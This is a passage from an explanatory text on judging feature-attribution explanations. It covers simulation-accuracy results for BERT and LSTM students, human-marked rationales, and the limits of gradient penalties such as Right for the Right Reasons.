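Withholding the highlights at the end stops a useless explanation from succeeding by giving away the teacher's label. For example, an explanation could mark the first few words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. Anyone who saw these marks could name the label without understanding the teacher, but the marks wouldn't help with an unmarked review.

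In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classifies film reviews, and each method highlighted 10% of the words. Pruthi and colleagues trained the student to put its attention on those words. For each method, the table shows the student's simulation accuracy after training on 1,000 reviews alongside comprehensiveness, the drop in the teacher's output when the highlighted words are removed.

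| Highlighted words | Simulation accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | – |
| Random | 90.6 | 0.04 |
| Marks that encode the label | 82.8 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 0.32 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 0.28 |

Highlights based on attention helped the student most, and not only when it learned through its own attention. They also helped an LSTM that had no attention layer and learned to predict the highlights as an additional task. LIME's highlights did not help this LSTM, although LIME found the words whose removal affected the teacher most. Across students and tasks, the ranking by simulation accuracy agreed only moderately with the rankings by removal tests (Kendall's tau 0.39). Pruthi and colleagues reply that removal tests give the teacher unnatural texts and may favour LIME, which fits its scores to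 such texts.

Unlike removal tests, the measure tests whether explanations of some predictions help to anticipate others. It can also be automated. Changing the settings of one type of student hardly affected the ranking (average tau 0.95), but the ranking was less stable across different students and ways of using the highlights (average tau 0.52).

But a highlight can help the student without showing what the teacher used. Suppose the teacher relies on "waste", the explanation highlights "boring", and most reviews that contain one also contain the other. A student that learns to look for "boring" will usually agree with the teacher. Only a review with just one of the two words would reveal the difference. The measure therefore gives high scores to highlights of words that are useful for the task, and a student with few examples benefits most from those. A faithful explanation can also get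 a low score if the student can't use it, for example because the teacher's cue is too complicated for a smaller network.

Some of the gain may not come from the content of the highlights. When the LSTM without attention learned from 4,000 reviews, random highlights raised its simulation accuracy from 71.1% to 75.8%, and marks that encode the label raised it to 77.4%. The paper doesn't flag either difference as statistically significant, but attention reached only 78.1% in the same setting. Comparing each method with random highlights, rather than with no highlights, would better show how much its choice of words contributed.

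### Regions marked by people

The map can also come from a person. In another experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, people had labelled film reviews and marked the passages that supported their labels. Training a BERT student to attend to these passages raised its accuracy on new reviews from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 examples, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Students tended to be less accurate when the researchers randomly unmarked more of the words, so the positions of the marks mattered.

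Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use expert annotations to penalise a model's input gradients selectively. One such penalty is

λ · Σᵢ mᵢ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where mᵢ is 1 for inputs that the expert considers irrelevant and 0 for the rest. In the invented hospital example, mᵢ would be 1 for the pixels of the corner mark. Ross and colleagues report that models trained with their method generalise much better when conditions differ between training and use. That is evidence of a change in what the models rely on, because a change in the maps alone would not improve predictions.

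The penalty doesn't guarantee such a change, however, because a saturated network can have a gradient of zero for an input that its output depends on. Suppose the output depends only on x, the brightness of the corner mark, which is 1 when the mark is present and 0 when it is absent. The output is 0 for x below 0.4, 1 for x above 0.6, and rises in a straight line between them. The gradient is then zero for every scan in the training set, so the penalty is zero and the gradient map leaves the mark dark.

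Penalizing Grad-CAM heatmaps or attention weights leaves similar loopholes, because a network can depend on a region where either map has low values. To check whether the network still uses a suspected cue, researchers have to change the cue itself, as in the tests with the source tag on horse photographs and the swapped backgrounds in Waterbirds-100.
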